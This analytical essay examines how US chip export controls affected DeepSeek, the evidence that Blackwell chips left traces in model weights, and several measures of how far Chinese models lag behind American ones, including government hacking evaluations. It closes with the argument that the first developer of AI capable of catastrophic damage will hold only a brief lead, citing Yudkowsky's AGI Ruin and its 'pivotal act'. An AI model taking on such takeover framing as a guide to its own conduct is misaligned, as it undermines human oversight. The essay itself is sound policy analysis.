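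Huawei confirmed on 24 April that its Ascend clusters would support V4. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* says that DeepSeek reportedly prepared for this at Beijing's direction. In February, an American official had predicted that DeepSeek would publicly credit Huawei's chips with the training, according to a Reuters report in Virginia Business. But CFR also says that DeepSeek's report on V4, unlike the one on V3, does not name the training chips.

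Chinese developers had little experience training models on domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared in January 2024.

### Traces of Blackwell chips

In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Its unnamed sources said that the chips first went into data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them. They said that after server companies had inspected the installations, the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China in parts (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). In February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained the model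 on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026).

The first technical evidence came on 12 November 2026 from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He looked for traces of the chip in the published weights themselves:

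1. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking starting values. They come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same initial number, called the seed.
2. The chip divides this job among many parallel workers, and the number of workers decides where each value ends up in the model.
3. Training changes almost all the values but leaves a few alone, such as the rows for symbols that never occurred in the training text.
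4. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for those that reproduce the surviving values.

Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats DePue's simplified example of the second step, in which one worker's three values land at positions 1, 49 and 97 with 48 workers, but at 1, 41 and 81 with 40 workers. The number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip uses, which is 132 for Hopper chips such as the H100, 148 for the Blackwell B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, each unit runs 2,048 workers on a large job. One worker's values should therefore land about 270,000 places apart on an H100 and 303,000 on a B300.

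DePue then ran the recovered settings on physical chips:

| Model | On an H100 | On a Blackwell B300 |
|---|---|---|
| V3: 57,344 surviving values | All reproduced | Not reproduced |
| V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model: 469 selected rows | Not reproduced | 445 rows reproduced exactly |

Coincidence cannot explain this. DePue calculated that the best accidental match in so large a search would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest evidence for each of six recent Chinese models, including both V4 models and Moonshot's Kimi K3, was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

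The V3 result does not settle the old dispute over H100s, because the H800, H100 and H200 leave the same trace. The V4 results also have several limits, most of which DePue states himself:

- **Training.** The trace identifies the chip that created the starting values. DeepSeek could have created them on a few Blackwells and then trained the model on something else.
- **Place and ownership.** The weights contain no sign of where the chips were, who owned them or how DeepSeek got access to them.
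- **Other chips.** AMD's MI300X can leave the same pattern if its user switches off about half of its processing units. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash, where 363 of 377 telling values matched Nvidia's arithmetic and none matched AMD's. He could not rule it out for the larger V4-Pro, though he thinks it very unlikely.
- **Later models.** He found no recognisable trace in V4.1-Flash.

There are also few independent checks. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he does not name them. The Vietnamese news report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, from Soha, says that the public code lacked V4-Pro's data two days after publication and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

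DePue's estimates of how many chips the companies used are much less certain than his identification of the type. He divided the number of operations needed to train each model by the number a Blackwell chip can do at 35% of its rated speed. For V4-Pro this gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news report from the day after DePue published, gives 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for five models together. His current best estimates for the five add up to between 6,600 and 9,250, so he seems to have revised them.

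DeepSeek could have used Blackwells without anyone smuggling them. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies can apparently rent them legally in data centres abroad. Mahadik's *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* gives Malaysia as an example of where they do so. If the American official's claim about Inner Mongolia is true, the export controls were breached, but the government has published no evidence for it.

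### Did the controls fail?

The argument that became popular in January 2025 runs like this:

1. Washington meant the controls to keep Chinese companies from building models near the frontier.
2. DeepSeek built two such models.
3. It built them with chips that the controls had not kept from it.
4. Therefore the controls failed.

Amodei doubts that anyone designed the controls to stop a country from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thinks their purpose is to keep China from getting the millions that he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require, probably in 2026 or 2027. He argues that a company can hide $1 billion of trade, but hardly $10 billion or $100 billion. This standard delays any test of the controls, which helps his argument. In 2022, however, officials expected Chinese developers to be stuck with a five-year-old chip, and by that standard the first rule plainly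 failed.

The second premise needs qualifying, because V3 and R1 trailed on long tasks and the models they matched were already some months old. The third is true of V3, but DeepSeek bought its H800s through a gap in the controls that Washington closed in October 2023. CSIS therefore blames the first version of the controls and thinks later versions can still slow China down, though not stop it.

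Critics of the controls reply that each new version will have gaps too. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) studies Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and had trained on H20s, chips that complied with the tightened rules. Tencent used a mixture of experts, lower-precision arithmetic and software that splits a model across many chips. The H20 also has more memory than the usual H100, 96 gigabytes against 80. The paper lists ways of getting banned chips as well, from stockpiling before a rule takes effect to buying through subsidiaries or renting abroad. But it compares Hunyuan-Large with open models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2, that trailed the best closed ones. The comparison is evidence that Tencent could build a good model on H20s, but not that it could build one at the frontier.

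Nvidia's chief executive also called the controls a failure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*. The controls had cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, which gave him a reason to think so.

Without the export controls, DeepSeek would probably have bought only H100s, so Amodei sees its mixture of chips as a sign that the controls worked. But The Information reported that the H800 was so close to the H100 that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the H800 was legal. DeepSeek may have had few H100s only because it didn't need them in 2023.

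Later evidence on smuggling is a more direct test of Amodei's claim that nobody could hide millions of chips. Fernholz writes that Epoch AI estimates about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. If so, Amodei was badly wrong. But Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports another Epoch AI estimate, that more than $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled through Malaysia from April 2024 to June 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 100,000 chips. The two estimates cover different routes and periods, but a twentyfold difference is a reason not to rely on the larger one.

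In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong reader of Amodei's essay also objected that if an American company built such a powerful model first, China could probably steal it almost at once, and a lead in chips would not prevent that. The reader conceded that China might then have too few chips to run enough copies to compete.

### Did the controls slow DeepSeek down?

People who think the controls worked can argue from DeepSeek's own difficulties:

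1. The controls left DeepSeek with fewer chips than it wanted.
2. The shortage limited its experiments, its training runs or its service to users.
3. As a result, its models came later or were weaker.
4. Therefore the controls slowed DeepSeek down.

The best evidence that the export controls constrained DeepSeek comes from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In a July 2024 interview he said his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. Few people outside China were listening then, and he had little to gain from an excuse. He had told another interviewer in 2023 that High-Flyer had "always aimed to deploy as much computational power as possible". DeepSeek's engineers also blamed regulation for the size of their cluster.

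Amodei supports the controls but disputes this premise. He wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, citing its reported 50,000 chips, which he estimated to be a third to a half of what the big American laboratories had. A company with a third of its rivals' chips is surely constrained to some degree, and the 50,000 figure is doubtful. His case for the controls rests on their later effects, so it does not depend on their having hurt DeepSeek by January 2025.

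There is decent evidence for the second premise. DeepSeek moved servers between serving users and research as demand rose and fell during the day. 36Kr's sources said DeepSeek postponed training a model to generate images and other media mainly because it lacked computing power and cash. When V4 came out, the cost of offering it to large numbers of users depended on Huawei's plans to produce more chips in the second half of 2026, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened*.

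The third premise is the hardest to establish. V4 was late, but a shortage of chips was only one possible cause. DeepSeek lost some of its main researchers to rivals such as Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Liang had put off raising money or building a profitable product, and opened the company to outside investors only in April 2026. The move to Huawei's chips probably did cost time, but if Beijing pressed for it, American rules were at most an indirect cause, since they gave the Chinese government its reason to want domestic chips but did not require DeepSeek to train on them. ChinaTalk's editors contrasted DeepSeek with other Chinese laboratories that relied on smuggled chips and Nvidia computing abroad, but that contrast looks less sharp after DePue's findings.

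V4 suggests that DeepSeek's computing power grew despite the controls. By the earlier calculation, a follower that matched the leader in December 2024 and got no new chips would have been about nine months behind by April 2026. DeepSeek estimated V4's lag at three to six months, though ChinaTalk's editors thought it was longer. Access to Blackwell chips is one likely reason the lag was not larger.

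### Did the controls make DeepSeek more efficient?

Some critics go further and say that the controls helped the company they were supposed to hold back:

1. The controls left DeepSeek short of computing and of fast links between chips.
2. The shortage led it to efficient methods that it would not otherwise have developed.
3. Those methods were worth more than the chips it went without.
4. Therefore the controls made DeepSeek stronger.

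Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* applies this to Chinese AI in general, saying that researchers "started to innovate out of necessity" after 2022. There is some statistical support. Jin and colleagues found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models and running them efficiently. They also counted forks, the copies that programmers make of a software project to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones.

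Jin and colleagues present this only as an association. OpenAI released ChatGPT about eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, and interest in language models would have jumped in China even without a ban. The study's data also cover thousands of developers, so they are weak evidence of why DeepSeek designed V3 as it did.

The export controls led to some of DeepSeek's efficient methods, but it is doubtful that they led to others. The H800's slow links explain V3's hand-written communication code, but not its mixture of experts or latent attention, which saved far more. DeepSeek also came from a trading firm that was used to optimizing its machines for speed. CSIS notes that high-frequency traders invest heavily in unusual data-centre engineering to gain nanoseconds, and that American AI laboratories recruit from the same industry. Amodei says the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's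 innovations, and CSIS says American firms had already discovered some of them without publishing them.

The third premise fails if rivals can use the methods too. Suppose a leader has four times a follower's chips, and the follower finds a way to get twice as much from each one. The leader's advantage falls from fourfold to twofold, then returns to fourfold once the follower publishes the method and the leader adopts it. DeepSeek did publish, and Amodei expected American companies to put such savings into larger models. His argument is reasonable, but the follower still benefits until the leader adopts the method, and it benefits permanently from methods that only help with restricted chips.

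A broader version of the argument is that Washington pushed China to build its own chips by cutting off access to Nvidia's. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi in February 2025 that his worries about domestic chips had eased, and that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. McGuire compared the performance and production plans of Huawei and Nvidia and concluded that Huawei was falling further behind. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia's chips for V4 fits McGuire's conclusion better than Ren's optimism, at least for training.

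### The missing comparison

Each of these arguments needs to know what DeepSeek would have done if it could have bought any chip it wanted:

effect of the controls = what DeepSeek did − what it would have done without them

Nobody has observed how DeepSeek would have done without the export controls. One substitute is to look at a similar company that the rules did not restrict, such as Mistral in France. Mistral could buy Nvidia's best chips, yet it released a large model with V3's general design a year after V3. So unrestricted access to chips is not enough to make a follower as quick as DeepSeek was. But Mistral had different researchers, a different owner and different customers, so its record cannot show how much better DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

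Another substitute is to compare DeepSeek's progress over different periods. It moved faster from V2 to V3 than from V3 to V4, and the controls had more time to take effect in the second period. But in that period DeepSeek also became famous, lost staff and tried to switch chips, while the US government banned the H20, allowed it again and then approved the H200.

DeepSeek had designed a network for up to 16,384 chips but installed about 2,048. With all 16,384, it could have done eight times as much computing for V3 in the same two months. On Epoch AI's trend, a frontier developer's effective computing grows 13.8-fold a year, so an eightfold increase takes 0.79 of a year (ln 8 ÷ ln 13.8), or nine to ten months. V3 matched models that were six or seven months old. By this rough calculation, the extra chips would have put DeepSeek ahead of the leaders in December 2024, which is hard to believe.

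The nine-month estimate assumes that DeepSeek would have spent nearly $500 million on H100s for a single cluster, that a run eight times larger would have worked the first time, and that the company would have developed the same methods even with plenty of chips. If any of these assumptions is false, the controls delayed DeepSeek by less than nine months, but nobody can tell how much less.

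## Whether the gap closed after R1

DeepSeek's later models trailed the leaders by more than R1 had, which counts against seeing R1 as a step in catching up. Other Chinese companies took over as the closest followers. In late 2026 the best of them was two to three months behind, closer than R1 had been, but only on a measure that tends to give short lags.

### DeepSeek's later models

Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. R1 scores 139.3, a little below OpenAI's o1, which came out about a month before R1. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scores 144.6. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, seven and a half months earlier.

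DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and estimated in its report that the model trailed the frontier by three to six months. CAISI (2026) called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but put the lag at about eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 roughly equalled Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

V4.1 Flash followed in September. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that its October version has 552 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token, and offers the best performance for its price on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. On 20 October, however, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked first among open models on the list kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models.

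### How CAISI got eight months

CAISI borrowed its method from exams. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty, treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. The chance *p* that a model solves a task is:

*p* = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is one unit lower, 27%.

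CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

The formula makes it easy to compare two models. The odds of success, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), equal e^(ability − difficulty). When one model's odds are divided by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels out and only the difference in ability remains. CAISI stretched its scale so that every 200 points multiply the odds by three:

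ratio of odds = 3^(difference in points ÷ 200)

V4 Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

- Opus 4.6 against V4 Pro: 199 points, so 3^1.0, or 3 times the odds
- GPT-5.5 against V4 Pro: 460 points, so 3^2.3, or about 12 times the odds

Twelve times the odds does not mean twelve times as many solved tasks. The effect depends on how hard the task is for V4:

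| V4 Pro's chance | Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 50% | 75% | 93% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

On easy tasks a user would hardly notice the difference. On tasks that V4 almost never manages, GPT-5.5 would succeed eight times as often.

The 460-point gap is between models available on the same day. To estimate the lag in months, CAISI looked for when the best American models had performed about as well as V4, and the closest match was GPT-5, from August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same week as V4, and it scored 261 points more than Opus 4.6, which had come out only 11 weeks before. If DeepSeek had released V4 a few weeks earlier, the same-day gap would probably have been much smaller, but GPT-5 would still have been the closest match.

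### Objections to CAISI's figure

CAISI weighted five fields equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each field equally. The table shows the nine benchmarks it ran on V4 and the resulting weight of each. Scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Weight | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | 20% | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 20% | 46 | 63 | 79 |
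| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 10% | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing bugs | 10% | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience, expert-level science | 10% | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 10% | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | 7% | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | 7% | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025, mathematics | 7% | 96 | 94 | 99 |

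V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and came within five points on two more. Nearly all of its deficit came from hacking, puzzles and PortBench, which together account for half the weight. ARC-AGI-2 counts three times as much as any mathematics test because it is the only test in its field. If every benchmark counted equally, V4's average shortfall against Opus 4.6 would fall from 7.7 percentage points to 4.8. This is only a rough check, because CAISI fitted a curve instead of averaging percentages, but it shows how much the choice of fields matters.

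A single ability score also describes V4 poorly. The formula assumes that models differ only in overall strength, but V4 matched the leaders in mathematics and was far behind them in hacking, so its score depends on the mix of tests.

CAISI has good answers to some of this. It committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results. The mathematics tests can hardly separate these models, because all of them score above 90%. Two of the tests on which V4 did worst, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, use questions that are not public. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result, so it probably set the model up correctly. But outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from only a subset of the tasks.

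The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* doubts CAISI's neutrality and objects to its chart, which shows the American trend line pulling away from the Chinese one. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between the two countries had stayed roughly constant.

### Epoch AI's series

In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 onwards, and the gap was always between four and 14 months. Epoch AI has also measured the lag of open-weight models, and most of the best of these are Chinese. It first estimated an average lag of three months and about 7 index points, then four months and 8 points for the first five months of 2026.

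The four-month and 8-point estimates of the gap do not fit together well. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years). Epoch AI also compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore probably at the low end.

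Part of the trouble is that companies release models in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three ways to handle this. Counting from the next model above the follower makes the lag too short, counting from the next one below makes it too long, and fitting smooth lines through both sets of scores avoids either error. R1 is a good example, because its 139.3 falls between o1-mini's 136.6 and o1's 142.7:

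| Method | Counted from | R1's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Next model above | o1, 17 December 2024 | 34 days |
| Straight line between the two | About 25 October 2024 | 87 days |
| Next model below | o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | 130 days |

One consistent way to compare R1's lag with later ones is to ask how long an American model stayed ahead of every Chinese one, which Epoch AI's scores allow for three models:

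| American model | First Chinese model to pass it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| o3, April 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 months |

By this count the lag doubled in the year after R1. The eight months for GPT-5 also agree with CAISI's estimate for V4, although Epoch AI uses a different set of benchmarks. But Kimi K2.5 beat o3 by only one point, and the uncertainty in each score spans about ten points, so any of these dates could be wrong by months.

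### Other general measures

Artificial Analysis averages tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, and changes the tests from time to time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a version of the index that keeps one scale over the years. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its developer published the weights to the first closed model with an equal or higher score:

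| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

The lag fell by half from R1 to K3.1 Pro. But six months before R1 came out, Llama was closer to the frontier than R1 would be, and Amazon, which could buy any chip it wanted, published a model almost six months behind the frontier. Five releases with such different lags are weak evidence of a trend.

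Raschka's method gives short lags because he counts from the release of the next model above. A model's lag is also shortest at release. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. By 3 December, Fable 5.1 was 93 days old, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to K3.1 Pro's 337. If no better open model appears until four months after K3.1 Pro, the lag will have grown to six months.

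Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's time horizons to estimate a lag of 4.4 months for open models in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It also estimated that the horizons of open models double every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5. At those rates, open models are 0.8 of a doubling behind (4.4 ÷ 5.5) and would gain 0.075 of a doubling each month (1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5), so they would catch up in about 11 months. This assumes that both fitted growth rates hold for a year, and Mozilla's chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy for open models.

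Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, using Chatbot Arena's ratings, found that the best American model was rated 9.3% above the best Chinese model in January 2024 but only 1.7% above it in February 2025, just after R1. On a rating of about 1,400, a 1.7% lead is 24 points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of the votes between the two models. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), a more recent report from the same Stanford institute also found that China was apparently erasing the American lead. However, votes on short exchanges are weak evidence of how many months Chinese models lag behind.

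The gap has recently narrowed most sharply on LiveBench, a public benchmark. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the American lead fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Bloomberg's analyst thought this cast doubt on the long-term stability of American supremacy. But a percentage lead is a poor measure of how far behind DeepSeek is in time, and V4.1 Flash still ranked only sixth on LiveBench.

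### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead had gone

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The newspaper belongs to Alibaba, whose own new model was part of the story. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He thought K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

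Taboga reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, third in the world behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Chatbot Arena voters preferred it to both in web page building tests.

However, ranking third behind two very recent models does not mean K3 was only a few weeks behind. K3 had not matched those two models, so its lag runs from the release of the first model at its own level. Raschka's 95 days is the time from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April to 27 July, when Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights. Measured to K3's launch on 16 July, the lag is 84 days, or nearly three months.

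Some reviewers thought even that was too short. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put the lag at four months or more and guessed six, partly because K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use and Moonshot had reported all its scores at maximum effort. Taboga's figures are consistent with this. K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, twice the median for other models, and was the slowest of the six models he compared.

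American companies also responded quickly. By mid-September K3 had fallen from third place to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times.

### Hacking tests

In a study published in July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) describes the study.

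The two ends of that range come from different tests. One is a set of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months old when V4 came out. The other test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, a lag of about seven months, and V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months old. METR had found the same pattern in R1, which did better on short problems than on long ones.

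AISI considers the network attack test weaker evidence because it used few scenarios. It also thinks its tests may slightly underrate the open models, because it did not tune its software to them.

A week after K3's launch, the British and American institutes published a joint test. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 beat GLM-5.2 but did far worse than the best American models:

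| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Not stated as one figure |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Network attack, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models finished it in six and seven. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the comparison shows the models' capabilities rather than what customers can get them to do. The institutes did not give the lag in months. K3's overall hacking score has a wide margin of error because it depends on ExploitBench alone, which asks a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

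Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability also gives a longer lag than the best of AISI's results. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### Whether the lag shrank, held or grew

Comparing each method only with itself removes much of the confusion:

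| Method | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a Chinese model to pass an American one, from Epoch AI's scores | 4 months, January 2025 | 8 months, April 2026 | Longer |
| Average lag of open-weight models (Epoch AI) | 3 months | 4 months, early 2026 | Slightly longer |
| Lag of open-weight models at release (Raschka) | 130 days, January 2025 | 64 days, November 2026 | Shorter |
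| Lag in hacking (AISI) | 6 to 10 months, 2025 | 4 to 7 months, mid-2026 | Shorter |
| Gap on LiveBench (Bloomberg Intelligence) | 15%, early 2026 | 3%, October 2026 | Smaller |

The measures that show a longer lag end in spring 2026, while those that show a shorter one run into the summer or autumn. The lag most likely grew after R1, reached eight or nine months by early 2026, and then shrank as Z.ai and Moonshot released stronger models. Over the whole period, it stayed between roughly two and nine months.

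*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis study by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), explains why the lag might widen and narrow in this way. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. A leading laboratory starts each era with a new idea and pulls ahead, and the others then work out what it did. The study also finds that open models match the first closed model of each new era in half the time they took in the previous one.

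Shorter delays could become true catching up, but they don't have to. A follower might take eight months to match the first model of one era and four months to match the first model of the next. If the leader improves twice as fast in the second era, the follower is just as far behind in ability when it matches that model. Three eras also allow only two comparisons, and the SemiAnalysis team chose the models and benchmarks for each era partly by personal taste.

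R1 is also an unusually strong starting point for the comparison, because its four-month lag equals the shortest that Epoch AI found for any Chinese model between 2023 and the end of 2025, when the average was seven months. Chinese developers lost ground relative to R1 for more than a year, but they stayed about level with the average and may have gained a little on it by late 2026. Most of the narrowing came before R1. Chow writes that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022.

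A change of one or two months is too small to be sure of, because estimates of V4's lag alone ran from two months to eight, a wider spread than most of the changes in the table. It is safer to say that, on these general measures, no Chinese model reached a new level before an American one did, and the best Chinese model never fell a year behind after R1. Both claims apply only to published models, and as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

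The newest estimates still disagree about whether the gap is widening or narrowing. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecast a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. Six days later, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Qian, a researcher at the British institute GovAI, points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations had for a year shown Chinese models behind while people kept describing China as about to catch up.

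thezvi thinks K3 trailed by fewer months than earlier Chinese models, but that "the months are denser now", possibly meaning that each month brings more progress. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag is a gap of 3.5 points at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one.

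## From one follower to the length of a leader's advantage

According to the short-window argument, the first developer of an AI system that could do catastrophic damage will have very little time before others match it. In that time it has to make its own system safe and deal with the risk from the systems others will build. Once others catch up, the outcome depends on the least careful of them, so the shorter the window, the less a careful developer gains by being first.

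The argument is older than DeepSeek. A well-known version appears in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where the AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky lists his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. He argues that because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, actors with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build AGI. He writes that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too.

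Yudkowsky's two years is too loose a figure to quote as a forecast. A few paragraphs later he has Facebook's AI laboratory catching up in six months and an open-source project in a year, and elsewhere he writes "six months or three years". He calculates none of these figures. His conclusion depends only on the leader losing its advantage before anyone has solved the safety problem. He thinks the leader would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single action drastic enough to stop everybody else from building a dangerous system. In his view, holding back would only delay the danger. A commenter in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, defends this last claim but adds that a treaty would help drastically.

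After January 2025, people began to give shorter estimates of the lead and to cite DeepSeek as evidence. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said DeepSeek had shown that Chinese models were months, not years, behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that most experts its author spoke to put China "at most six to nine months" behind. It also says R1 replicated o1 within a month, which is true only if one ignores the earlier o1-preview. Lim (2025), in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.*, quotes a more cautious judgement from CSIS, that it is "unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two".

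Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told a conference in June 2025 that, before the company released its first reasoning model, her team had told senior American officials that OpenAI was four to six months ahead (The Washington Times, 2025). DeepSeek matched the model about five months later. Mulligan was surprised that a Chinese company was the first to catch up. A leader may therefore be able to forecast how long its lead will last, though this is one forecast about one kind of model.

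None of these people was talking about a system that could destroy the world. To get from chatbots in 2025 to such a system, the argument has to run roughly like this:

1. DeepSeek matched the leaders' published models within months.
2. Those published models were the best the leaders had.
3. A lag measured on benchmarks also holds for whatever capability makes a system dangerous.
4. A follower that matches one model can also match what the leader does with many copies of it.
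5. Leaders will go on publishing and selling their models, so followers can go on learning from them.
6. Progress will not feed on itself in a way that lets the leader pull away.
7. Therefore the first developer of very powerful AI will have only months before others match it.

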